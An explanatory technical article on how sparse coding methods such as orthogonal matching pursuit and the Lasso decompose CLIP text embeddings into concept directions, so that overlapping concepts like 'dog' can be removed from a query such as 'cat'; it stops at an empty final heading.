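# Sparse decomposition of text embeddings for removing unwanted concepts in multimodal models

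## What is a concept direction, and why do the directions of different concepts overlap?

Sparse decomposition of text embeddings is a way to remove an unwanted concept from the vectors that a multimodal model uses to represent words and pictures. CLIP, a widely used multimodal model, turns a photograph and a phrase into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and scores how well they match. A heatmap, or saliency map, can then show which regions of the image the score depends on. If a user requests the heatmap for "cat" on a photograph that shows only a dog, it often highlights the dog. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) traces this error to the vectors for the two words, which point partly in the same direction. Decomposition is meant to express the vector for "cat" as a weighted sum of named concepts, including "dog", plus a remainder that they don't account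 for. A user could then delete the "dog" part and query the model with the rest, without retraining the model.

### How CLIP scores a match

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that output vectors of the same length (512 numbers in one common version). Each vector is the embedding of an image or a text, and both kinds lie in the joint embedding space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Matching every image in a batch with every text gives about a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. Training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs score high and the others low.

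The score is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and −1 for opposite vectors. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine of two embeddings u and v is their inner product u · v. The training loss also uses a number called the temperature, which sets how sharply it separates a good match from a slightly worse one. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, a text whose cosine with an image is 0.05 higher than another text's is about 150 times as probable.

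This training does not fix a list of categories. To classify a photograph, Radford and colleagues put each candidate label into the template "A photo of a {label}.", embedded the texts, and picked the label whose text had the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. The embedding of a phrase therefore works as a detector for the thing the phrase names.

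In practice, a concept direction is a unit vector that represents a concept. The simplest choice is the normalised embedding of the concept's name. The embedding of a single phrase is noisy, so many researchers average the embeddings of several phrases. Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 templates per class on ImageNet, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single template. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the normalised average of several caption embeddings for each concept.

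### Do concepts add up?

Deleting a concept by vector arithmetic makes sense only if the model stores concepts in a way that adds up. The assumption has a name, the linear representation hypothesis, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) defines as the view that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. Early evidence came from word vectors, where "man" minus "woman" is roughly "king" minus "queen". A newer formulation, which Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, set out, treats each embedding as a sum over attributes:

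f(X) ≈ Σ c_b D_b

Here D_b is the vector of attribute b, c_b is its non-negative weight, and only a few weights are above zero for any one object. On this account, a dog's embedding might combine vectors for "animal", "fur" and "pet".

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, put the assumption to a simple test before building a decomposition method on it. They took two images and pasted one into the top left quarter of a blank canvas and the other into the bottom right quarter. For text, they appended one caption to another. They embedded the two inputs and the combination separately, and then looked for the weights w_a and w_b that best satisfy

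w_a z_a + w_b z_b = z_ab

If CLIP were perfectly additive, the combined embedding would lie in the plane of the other two. On three image datasets, the average weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, and the fitted vector had an average cosine of 0.75 to 0.76 with the actual combined embedding. The fit was closer for captions, with weights of 0.59 and 0.47 and a cosine of 0.88.

Bhalla and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, which seems about right. The square of the cosine gives the share of the combined embedding's squared length that the fit explains, roughly 58% for images and 77% for captions. Part of the image fit reflects a similarity that all CLIP image embeddings share. They report an average cosine of around 0.3 between two images, and three vectors with only that much similarity would yield weights of about 0.23 and a cosine of about 0.37. The measured values are far higher.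 Still, a mixture of the parts fails to explain about two fifths of the combined image embedding's squared length, though the blank half of the canvas may account for some of this. Any method that assumes additivity will have the same kind of error.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that linearity in vision models is often "fragmented", meaning that a direction holds within one group of images but not another, though CLIP-like models are more consistent than models trained on fixed labels. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations are treated as the same, and the additive version is the one that matters for removing concepts.

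### How much the directions overlap

Additivity causes trouble because the directions of different concepts are not perpendicular, so deleting one concept also changes others. Bilgiç and colleagues embedded the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and computed the cosine for each of the 499,500 pairs. The lowest was 0.097, so no pair was perpendicular, even though the classes range from dog breeds to household objects. The mean was 0.59 and the median 0.61.

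The highest value was 1.0000, probably because ImageNet has two classes called "crane". Radford and colleagues point out that one is the bird and the other is the machine. The text encoder can't tell them apart from the class name alone. A direction built from a name represents the word with all its senses, so two unrelated concepts can have identical directions if their names are spelled the same.

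A little arithmetic shows what a typical overlap does. Suppose "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.6. Then

cat = 0.6 · dog + 0.8 · r

where r is a unit vector perpendicular to "dog". Any image's score for "cat" now contains six tenths of its score for "dog", whether or not there is a cat in the picture, and a heatmap built from the score carries the same admixture. Bilgiç and colleagues checked whether more overlap really goes with more false signal, using heatmaps for absent objects from five different methods. The correlation was positive every time, from 0.18 to 0.35. That confirms the direction of the effect, but even the largest value accounts for only about 12% of the variation, so overlap between names is a poor predictor of how bad any particular heatmap will be.

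### What all texts share, and what only related texts share

These cosines arise partly from a component that nearly every text embedding contains, whatever the text is about, and partly from similarity in meaning between the concepts.

*ReCLIP* (2023), a method for adapting CLIP to new image collections, shows the common component in CIFAR10, a dataset with ten everyday classes. The class names had an average cosine of 0.82 with one another, compared with 0.23 between a class name and the images it describes. Removing the single direction that the names most had in common reduced their average cosine with one another to 0.0005. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) reports the same pattern in a wider comparison. CIFAR10 class names are closer to a list of ImageNet labels, regardless of the labels' content, than to images of their own classes. The same is true in BLIP, another vision-language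 model.

The average cosine over all pairs gives the size of this component, because for vectors of length one it is almost exactly the squared length of their mean vector. The ImageNet average of 0.59 therefore implies that about 59% of the squared length of a typical class-name embedding is the same for all 1,000 classes. On CIFAR10 the share is above 80%. Whether two classes are related in meaning has to be judged from how their cosine differs from the average. Even when the average is near zero, as in *ReCLIP*, individual pairs need not be perpendicular, so "cat" and "dog" may still have a positive cosine while "cat" and "truck" have a negative one.

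Much of the common component seems to have little to do with meaning. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that a neural network's embeddings lie in a narrow cone even before training. In an image network with random weights, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine of 0.99, and the cone persisted when the inputs were pure noise. They proved that, under mild conditions, a random layer with a standard nonlinearity very probably increases the cosine between any two vectors, so the cone narrows with depth. Training widens the cone but doesn't eliminate it. In CLIP's trained text encoder, the embeddings of 5,000 captions still had an average pairwise cosine of 0.51.

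However, the common part still carries some information. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) found that embeddings of frequent themes lie closer to the mean vector than those of rare ones. They attribute this to the training task, which treats only one caption in a batch as correct for each image. An ordinary street scene fits many of the captions, so an embedding nearer the average lowers the penalty for matching the ones counted as wrong. An embedding's closeness to the mean therefore partly reflects how common its content is.

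The directions of related concepts also overlap because the concepts share attributes. *LiteEmbed* (2026) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to CLIP's text embeddings of animals, vehicles and food. The first component separates broad categories, so a British Shorthair cat lies far from an SUV, while two cat breeds, Maine Coon and Bengal, lie close together. The fourth component captures finer distinctions between breeds. This pattern is what we would expect if each embedding is a sum of attribute vectors. Bangachev and colleagues show that the inner product of two such embeddings is approximately a sum over the attributes both objects have, plus small terms for interference between attributes and for noise. "Cat" and "dog" have a high inner product because both contain "animal". *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes concept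 directions as hierarchical in this sense, with the direction for "mammal" containing the one for "animal".

The interference term accounts for little of the overlap, though it is sometimes given as the main reason. A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular vectors, so 1,000 class names cannot all be perpendicular. But two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, far below 0.59.

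A high cosine similarity also doesn't always mean that people would judge two concepts to be similar. *CRCE* (2025), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, cites evidence that distances in CLIP's embedding space can disagree with human judgements of similarity. It argues against relying on those distances alone to decide what a model should erase.

### The modality gap and mean-centring

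Image embeddings also have a common component, which differs from that of text embeddings. The offset between the image and text regions is called the modality gap. Liang and colleagues, who first described it, measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of CLIP's image and text embeddings, which lie on a sphere of radius one. Levi and Gilboa could tell images from captions without error on MS-COCO, a standard dataset of captioned photographs, using only two of the 512 coordinates.

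Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the encoders' different random starting weights, which place their embeddings in two different cones that training fails to bring together. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists competing explanations, including insufficient training and captions that carry less information than the images. The most telling experiment is in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, where Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained both on the same kind of data, altered views of handwritten digits. The two sets of embeddings coincided at first but, at a temperature of 0.01, separated as soon as training began. Neither different data nor different starting weights can explain this separation.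 They argue that the loss rewards low scores for wrong pairs, and that two independent encoders can easily lower those scores by moving all of one encoder's embeddings away from all of the other's.

The offset shared by all text embeddings matters little for classification, because a classifier compares one image with many texts and the offset adds the same amount to every score. The offset does not cancel out in a heatmap for a single word, or in a decomposition that approximates an image embedding by combining text embeddings, so it can affect both.

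The usual remedy is mean-centring. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models the text embedding of "an image of a dog" as the mean of all text embeddings plus a component for "dog", so that subtracting the mean leaves the concept. In practice one subtracts the text mean from each text and the image mean from each image, and rescales the results to length one:

z′ = (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

Bhalla and colleagues report that before this step, the average cosine similarity was around 0.3 between pairs of images and between pairs of captions, and near zero between images and captions. Afterwards, all three averages were zero.

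Centring changes some predictions because subtracting the image mean shifts each class's score by a different amount. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) found that the effect on CLIP's accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points on a set of flower photographs to a gain of 4.1 on satellite images (15.3 with a generic prompt). It recommends centring only as a diagnostic.

Centring also leaves most of the overlap between related concepts in place, because it subtracts the same vector from every text's embedding, while what "cat" shares with "dog" differs from what it shares with "sofa". The result also depends on which texts are averaged. An average over animal names would contain the "animal" component, so subtracting it would remove that component from all of them, whereas subtracting an average over a general vocabulary leaves most of the component in both "cat" and "dog".

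## How does sparse coding split an embedding into named concepts and a residual?

Mean-centring leaves "cat" and "dog" with a positive cosine, so removing what they share takes a method that treats each concept separately. Sparse coding writes an embedding x as a weighted sum of a few concept directions plus a remainder:

x = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_N d_N + r

or, in matrix form, x = Dw + r. The dictionary D is the collection of concept directions d₁ to d_N, all of length one, and each member of it is an atom. The list of weights w is the sparse code, so called because nearly all of its entries are zero. The vector r is the residual, the part of x that the weighted atoms don't account for. If x is the embedding of "cat" and the atoms are "dog", "fur" and "sofa", the residual is whatever "cat" has that those three can't supply.

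### Why the weights need an extra rule

The equation alone doesn't determine the weights. SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues' method for decomposing CLIP's image embeddings, uses a dictionary of 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions, which gives 512 equations for 15,000 unknowns. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is called overcomplete, and its atoms can cancel out, so Dn = 0 for some non-zero lists of weights n. If w reproduces x exactly, then so does w + cn for every number c, so there are infinitely many exact solutions.

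The same vector can often be written as a weighted sum of atoms in more than one way. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) is one copy of the third atom. It is also 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, or any mixture of these two sums, such as weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on the three atoms. Sparse coding favours the code with the fewest non-zero weights, which here is the third atom alone. The user imposes this preference on the assumption that an image or a text contains only a few concepts.

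The preference for sparse explanations can also produce a useless answer. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* that the sparsest explanation for an image of a cat is "cat". To learn what "cat" has in common with other concepts, one has to leave "cat" out of the dictionary.

Exact sparse codes almost never exist anyway. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proves that the vectors a dictionary can reproduce with fewer atoms than the space has dimensions form a set of measure zero, so a vector drawn at random has no chance of being one of them. The practical goal is therefore the best approximation with at most k atoms:

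minimise ‖x − Dw‖² with at most k non-zero weights

There are about 1.6 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 10 atoms from 15,000, which is too many to try. Finding the best choice is NP-hard for unrestricted dictionaries, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The usual methods either build the code greedily, one atom at a time, or replace the limit on the number of atoms with a penalty that is easier to handle.

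### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) is the standard greedy method. It begins with the residual equal to x and no selected atoms, and then repeats three steps:

1. Select. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom, and add the atom with the largest absolute value to the selected set S.
2. Refit. Choose the weights of all the atoms in S afresh by least squares, so that the distance between x and their weighted sum is as small as possible.
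3. Update. Subtract the new weighted sum from x to get the new residual.

It stops after a set number of atoms, or once the residual is short enough.

The selection rule follows from a small identity. If an atom d has inner product c with the residual, then subtracting c copies of d gives

‖r − c d‖² = ‖r‖² − c²

so the atom with the largest absolute c offers the largest immediate reduction. An older method, matching pursuit, makes only this one subtraction at each step. It never refits the selected weights together, so a later subtraction can bring back some of an atom that an earlier one removed. OMP's refit is what makes its residual orthogonal to all the selected atoms at once.

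The same identity proves this. If the residual still had a non-zero inner product c with some selected atom d after a refit, adding c to the weight of d would shorten the residual. But least squares has already made the residual as short as possible, so c must be zero for every selected atom. The argument doesn't extend to atoms outside S, because the refit doesn't change their weights. The next selection step depends on the residual's inner products with those atoms, which are generally non-zero.

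Written as a formula, with D_S for the matrix of selected atoms (assumed linearly independent), the residual is

r = x − D_S (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹ D_Sᵀ x

The result depends only on the final set of atoms, not the order in which OMP found them. If OMP runs until it has selected every atom in a short list of distractors, the result is therefore the same as an ordinary projection against all of them. The greedy selection makes a difference only when OMP stops before selecting them all.

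OMP never selects the same atom twice, because the residual is orthogonal to every atom already selected. Tropp notes that the residual must reach zero after as many steps as there are dimensions. With a dictionary that spans the space, 512 steps would leave nothing of a 512-dimensional CLIP embedding in the residual. Bilgiç and colleagues, who use the residual as a cleaned text query, tried stopping after 3 to 80 atoms.

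### A worked example in three dimensions

Take two atoms with a cosine of 0.6, about the average for ImageNet class names, and a vector t of length one:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0)

d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

t = (0.6, 0.5, 0.6245)

The inner products with t are 0.6 for d₁ and 0.76 for d₂, so OMP selects d₂ first and gives it a weight of 0.76. The residual is

t − 0.76 d₂ = (0.144, −0.108, 0.6245)

Its inner product with d₂ is 0.0864 − 0.0864 = 0, as expected, but its inner product with d₁ is 0.144. Stopping here would leave a vector that is free of d₂ but still contains some d₁.

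In the second round, OMP selects d₁ and refits both weights. Only d₂ contributes to the second coordinate of t, so 0.8 w₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.625. The first coordinate gives w₁ + 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.6, so w₁ = 0.225. The residual is (0, 0, 0.6245), which is perpendicular to both atoms. Its squared length is 0.39, so the two atoms account for 61% of the squared length of t and the residual for the other 39%.

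The weight on d₂ fell from 0.76 to 0.625 although neither t nor d₂ changed. When d₂ was the only atom available, its weight also included part of d₁'s contribution, because the two atoms overlap. A weight therefore depends on which other atoms are in the code, so neither 0.76 nor 0.625 measures the amount of d₂ in t.

The orthogonality also applies only to the atoms used in the decomposition. Suppose the dictionary lacked a third concept, (0.8, 0, 0.6). The residual, rescaled to length one, is (0, 0, 1), and its cosine with the missing concept is 0.6.

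### The Lasso and the elastic net

The other common approach replaces the count of non-zero weights with the sum of their absolute values. This is the Lasso:

minimise ‖x − Dw‖² + 2λ Σ|w_j|

λ sets how heavily the sum of the weights counts relative to the fit. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the global minimum without trying combinations of concepts. Bhalla and colleagues use this form in SpLiCE, with values of λ that leave 5 to 20 non-zero weights.

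To see why most weights end up at exactly zero, consider raising one weight from zero by a small amount δ. The squared error falls by about 2δ(d_j · r), while the penalty rises by 2λδ. The change pays only if d_j · r is greater than λ, so atoms that match the residual less well than that stay out. An atom that does get in gains weight until the two effects balance. At the solution, then,

- every atom with a positive weight has d_j · r = λ;
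- every atom with a negative weight has d_j · r = −λ;
- every atom with zero weight has an inner product with r between −λ and λ.

The Lasso residual is not orthogonal to the atoms in the code, so it still contains some of the concepts meant to be removed. It has the same small inner product with each of those atoms. In the worked example with λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.1 on d₁ and 0.5 on d₂, and the residual is (0.2, 0.1, 0.6245). Rescaled to length one, this residual has a cosine of 0.30 with both concepts. Using the Lasso only to choose the atoms, then refitting their weights by least squares, fixes this and gives the same kind of residual as OMP. An advantage of the Lasso is that λ limits its residual's inner product with every atom in the dictionary, including those left out of the code.

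SpLiCE also requires that no weight be negative. Bhalla and colleagues argue that negative weights seldom mean anything, because a word like "tiger", unlike "day", has no opposite. They also found that even antonyms are not each other's negatives in CLIP's space. Allowing negative weights brought the reconstructed embeddings marginally closer to the originals, but the selected concepts matched human captions less well because concepts with negative weights often weren't in the picture.

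Negative weights can also arise from overlap between atoms alone. Replace t in the example with (0.2, 0.9, 0.387), which has a cosine of +0.2 with d₁. OMP gives d₂ a weight of 1.125 and d₁ a weight of −0.475. The weight on d₁ is negative, even though t points slightly towards d₁, because it cancels the excess of d₁ that d₂ brings in. If weights must be non-negative and λ is zero, only d₂ is used, with a weight of 0.84, and the residual has an inner product of −0.304 with d₁. The non-negative form sets no lower limit on the inner products between the residual and the atoms it leaves out, so the residual can point away from a concept that nobody tried to remove.

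Requiring non-negative weights restricts which embeddings the dictionary can reconstruct exactly. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe the non-negative combinations of a set of atoms as a cone. An embedding outside the cone leaves a residual however many atoms the code uses, whereas OMP, which allows negative weights, can always reduce the residual to zero with enough atoms.

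The elastic net adds a second penalty, on the squared weights:

minimise ‖x − Dw‖² + 2λ Σ|w_j| + ρ Σ w_j²

The squared term discourages large weights and so spreads the weight over similar atoms. The two identical "crane" embeddings are an extreme case. The Lasso is indifferent to how the weight divides between them, while the elastic net gives each of them half. OMP would pick one and never the other. The cost is a residual that retains more of the selected concepts, since the balance for an atom with a positive weight is now

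d_j · r = λ + ρ w_j

The more heavily the code uses an atom, the more of that atom remains in the residual. This is a drawback when the goal is to remove the dominant distractor, because that distractor leaves the most behind.

The results for t side by side, with ρ also set to 0.2:

| Method | Weight on d₁ | Weight on d₂ | r · d₁ | r · d₂ | Squared length of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMP, one atom | 0 | 0.76 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.42 |
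| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0.144 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.086 | 0.40 |
| OMP, two atoms | 0.225 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Lasso | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Elastic net | 0.133 | 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

### When is the sparse code the right one?

All these methods return a code. Whether it names the concepts that actually make up the embedding is a separate matter, and the classical theory answers it in terms of coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms of the dictionary. If an exact code uses fewer than

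(1 + 1/coherence) / 2

atoms, then it is the only code that sparse, and OMP finds it.

The uniqueness half goes back to Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. If x had two different exact codes with at most m atoms each, their difference would be a combination of at most 2m atoms that adds up to zero. The atom with the largest absolute weight in that combination could then be written as a combination of the others, with weights at most 1 in size. Its inner product with itself is 1, and its inner product with each of the others is at most the coherence. Hence 1 ≤ (2m − 1) × coherence, so m ≥ (1 + 1/coherence)/2. If m is smaller than this, x has at most one exact code with m or fewer atoms.

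Tropp proved the half about OMP. He starts from a sharper condition on the particular atoms in the true code. For each atom outside the code, he finds the weighted sum of true atoms that best approximates it and adds up the absolute values of the weights. If the total is below 1 for every outside atom, OMP selects only true atoms. He then shows that every code with fewer than (1 + 1/coherence)/2 atoms meets this condition.

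Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) can pick a wrong concept when concept vectors overlap. As a made-up example, let "cat" be (1, 0, 0), "dog" (0, 1, 0) and "pet" (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and let an image contain a cat and a dog in equal parts, so that its embedding is x = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The inner products with x are 0.71 for "cat", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.85 for "pet", so OMP first picks "pet", which is not in the true code. With an equal mixture, this happens whenever the cosines of "pet" with the two animals add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.2. The second step adds one of the animals, say "cat". Stopping at these two atoms leaves a residual whose inner product with "dog" is still 0.31. A third step would add "dog", and the refit would then set the weight of "pet" to zero.

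### What the guarantee covers for CLIP

The coherence guarantee covers few codes in practice. A code with two atoms needs a coherence below 1/3, and one with ten atoms needs a coherence below 1/19, or about 0.053. Bhalla and colleagues pruned their vocabulary so that no two atoms have a cosine above 0.9. At a coherence of 0.9, the limit is 1.06 atoms, so the guarantee covers only a code of one atom, while they recommend codes of about 10 to 30. The raw ImageNet class names have a coherence of 1 because two classes are named "crane", so the guarantee doesn't cover even a single atom.

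A better choice of words wouldn't change this. There is a lower limit, the Welch bound, on how far apart N unit vectors can be in d dimensions:

coherence ≥ √( (N − d) / (d (N − 1)) )

For 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two atoms is at least about 0.043, and the formula then gives 12.01. The guarantee therefore covers codes of at most 12 atoms, even in the best possible arrangement, where "cat" would be no closer to "kitten" than to "parliament". Among 15,000 random directions, the closest pair would typically have a cosine of about 0.25, and the guarantee would cover codes of at most two atoms.

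These figures are for a worst-case guarantee, which covers every combination of m atoms with every possible set of weights. A single combination that fails is enough to break it, so exceeding the limit doesn't show whether OMP will fail on a particular embedding. Tropp does show that the condition can't be relaxed in general, because some dictionaries have failures just beyond it. He also shows that whenever his sharper condition fails for a set of atoms with unique codes, OMP will fail on some vector built from those atoms, though that vector may be nothing like the embedding of a photograph.

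Two papers give more favourable results. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS* (2014) shows that the limit rises when the weights fall off quickly from largest to smallest, and approaches 1/coherence for a steep decline. This would raise the limit for the ideal dictionary from 12 atoms to 23, but at a coherence of 0.9 the limit is still one. *Sparse Approximation and Recovery by Greedy Algorithms* proves that OMP recovers random sparse vectors with high probability, but real images are not random in that sense. A photograph of a dog probably needs "dog", "puppy" and "pet" together, and atoms that close to one another are the hardest to tell apart.

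The guarantee assumes an exact sparse code, which embeddings don't have, so decomposing them leaves a residual. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) state that finding sparse representations is in general unstable under noise, but prove that it becomes stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. Tropp also gives a bound for inexact codes. If m is at most a third of 1/coherence, the residual that OMP leaves after m atoms is at most √(1 + 6m) times as long as the shortest possible with m atoms. In the ideal dictionary, this covers seven atoms, with a factor of about 6.6. But an OMP residual is never longer than the embedding, which has length one, so the bound is informative only if the best seven atoms leave a residual shorter than about 0.15, or 2.3% of the squared length.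 CLIP embeddings seem far from meeting this condition.

The theory therefore can't establish whether OMP picks the right concepts from CLIP embeddings, so we need experiments. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on artificial embeddings generated from a tree of concepts seven levels deep, with 3,280 atoms in 50 dimensions. The correct code for each embedding was known: it was the path from the top of the tree to one of its leaves. Each atom was the difference between a concept and its parent, so "polar bear" minus "bear" might represent white fur. Standard OMP recovered the path less accurately than a version that moves down the tree one level at a time and keeps several candidate paths open. The same held for CLIP image embeddings on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The comparison somewhat favours the tree-based version, because it is given the tree in advance and the score favours codes that follow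 a path. The results are still direct evidence that plain OMP picks wrong atoms when concepts are nested, as "cat", "mammal" and "animal" are.

Selecting the wrong atoms matters less for removing concepts than for explaining an image, because least squares alone guarantees that the residual is perpendicular to every selected atom, right or wrong. However, OMP can still use its steps on "pet" and stop before it reaches "dog".

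### Do CLIP embeddings have sparse codes at all?

A perfect algorithm would still need a sparse code to find. Bhalla and colleagues set out conditions under which one exists. They suppose that a list of concept strengths generates each image and each caption, together with incidental details such as lighting, camera orientation or an arbitrary choice between synonyms. A sparse decomposition then exists if four things hold:

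1. Sparsity: each image or text involves only a few of the possible concepts.
2. Purity: the embedding depends on the concepts and not on the incidental details.
3. Linearity: the embedding is a linear function of the concept strengths.
4. Alignment: the image encoder and the text encoder give the same embedding for the same concepts.

Under the proof's assumptions of purity and linearity, an image embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, weighted by the concept's strength. Sparsity limits the sum to a few concepts, and alignment allows text vectors to replace the image vectors. The proof also needs a fifth assumption, stated only in the appendix, that the embedding of a concept's name is the vector for that concept. This fails for a word like "crane", which names both a bird and a machine.

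Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. Sparsity is the most plausible of them, but the evidence they cite for it comes from linguistic studies in which people describe an object with up to 20 properties, not from CLIP. The 5 to 20 concepts in a SpLiCE code aren't evidence for or against sparsity, because the penalty was set to produce about that many.

Purity looks doubtful given Bhalla and colleagues' own results. Sparse codes over their vocabulary reconstructed the original embeddings poorly as measured by cosine similarity, often no better than codes over 15,000 random directions, though they classified images far better. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that CLIP also encodes non-semantic "noise" that concept names can't express. This explanation is reasonable, and it means that much of the residual may be unrelated to any nameable concept. The line between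 concepts and incidental details is also unclear. The theory counts lighting and camera orientation as incidental, yet two of the published decompositions contain the concepts "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

Linearity can't hold exactly, because CLIP scales every embedding to length one. If it did, doubling the strength of every concept would double the embedding's length, which is fixed. At best, the embedding's direction is linear in the concepts, and even that was only roughly true in the test with pasted images.

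The alignment condition does not hold as stated because of the modality gap between image and text embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues found that this gap prevents a non-negative decomposition unless they centre both sets of embeddings first. Centring only makes the averages match, which is less than the condition requires.

The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an embedding may have a good sparse code even when one of them fails. How much each condition matters also depends on the task. When the vector is a text query and the atoms are also texts, as in the method of Bilgiç and colleagues, both come from the same encoder, so the argument no longer requires alignment. It still requires linearity, which held up better for captions than for images in the tests on combined inputs.

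## Should the unwanted part be projected out or subtracted by its coefficient?

A sparse code splits an embedding into parts, and removing a concept means choosing which parts to keep. Let U be the weighted sum of the unwanted atoms, K the weighted sum of all the other atoms in the code, and r the residual. Then

x = U + K + r

Three different operations on this sum go by the name of concept removal, and they are easy to confuse:

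| Operation | What remains | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the residual | r | U and K |
| Subtract the unwanted share | K + r | U |
| Rebuild from the kept atoms | K | U and r |

Keeping only the residual discards everything the dictionary can express, so it makes sense only when the dictionary contains nothing worth keeping. Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), by Bilgiç and colleagues, meets this condition because its dictionary atoms are distractors. K is then zero, so keeping the residual is the same as subtracting the unwanted share.

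Subtracting the unwanted share is the most conservative of the three options. If the sparse code has zero weight on every unwanted atom, x does not change.

Rebuilding from the kept atoms, as SpLiCE does, also loses whatever the dictionary can't express, which is a lot for CLIP. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* reports this problem in a comparison of erasure methods on several image classifiers, whose embeddings it mapped into CLIP's space and back. For two classifiers built on VGG19, an older image network, rebuilding often changed the predicted class before any concept was erased, so SpLiCE had to be left out of the comparison for both.

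### The red apple

Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *PaCE*, illustrate the choice between projecting and subtracting with a vector that means "red apple", from which a user wants to remove "red". In numbers, let

red = (1, 0)

apple = (0.6, 0.8)

x = red + apple = (1.6, 0.8)

The two concepts have a cosine of 0.6, and x has an inner product of 1.6 with each of them.

Orthogonal projection subtracts everything in x that points along "red", which is 1.6 copies of it, and leaves (0, 0.8). The score for "red" is 0, but the score for "apple" is 0.64, where "apple" alone would score 1. The missing 0.36 is 0.6², the square of the component of "apple" along "red".

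Subtracting by coefficient instead uses the code, which gives each concept a coefficient of 1. Subtracting "red" once leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly "apple". The result scores 1 on "apple" but still scores 0.6 on "red".

For two concepts with cosine c, projection reduces the wanted score from 1 to 1 − c², while subtraction leaves an unwanted score of c. Both errors are zero when c is zero and grow with c. When c is 0.59, the average for ImageNet class names, projection leaves a wanted score of 0.65 and subtraction leaves an unwanted score of 0.59. When c is 0.9, these scores are 0.19 and 0.9.

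A method called Ortho, which *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* introduces, seems at first to avoid both errors. It sets the score of the erased concept to zero and holds the scores of all the other concepts at their original values:

x′ = x − C (CᵀC)⁺ (Cᵀx − t)

C is the matrix of concept directions, t lists the scores that x′ should have, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which works like an inverse but exists for every matrix. For the red apple, t is 0 for "red" and 1.6 for "apple", and the result is (0, 2), which equals 2.5 times "apple" minus 1.5 times "red". The original "apple" score of 1.6 included 0.6 that came from "red", and Ortho preserves this inflated score by making the vector longer.

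The extra length does nothing for a model that compares vectors by their cosine:

| Vector | Inner product with "red" | Inner product with "apple" | Cosine with "red" | Cosine with "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Orthogonal projection, (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Subtraction, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ortho, (0, 2) | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

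If "red" and "apple" have cosine c, a vector perpendicular to "red" can have a cosine of at most √(1 − c²) with "apple", here 0.8, because only that much of "apple" is perpendicular to "red". When the directions overlap and the score is a cosine, as in CLIP, an edit must therefore either leave some similarity to "red" or limit the similarity to "apple".

Ortho also needs a vocabulary with fewer concepts than the embedding has dimensions. If the concepts to be kept span all 512 dimensions, fixing their scores fixes the whole vector, so the score for "red" can't change. The formula then returns a compromise that misses some of the required scores. The experiments used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts.

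### Same information, different scores

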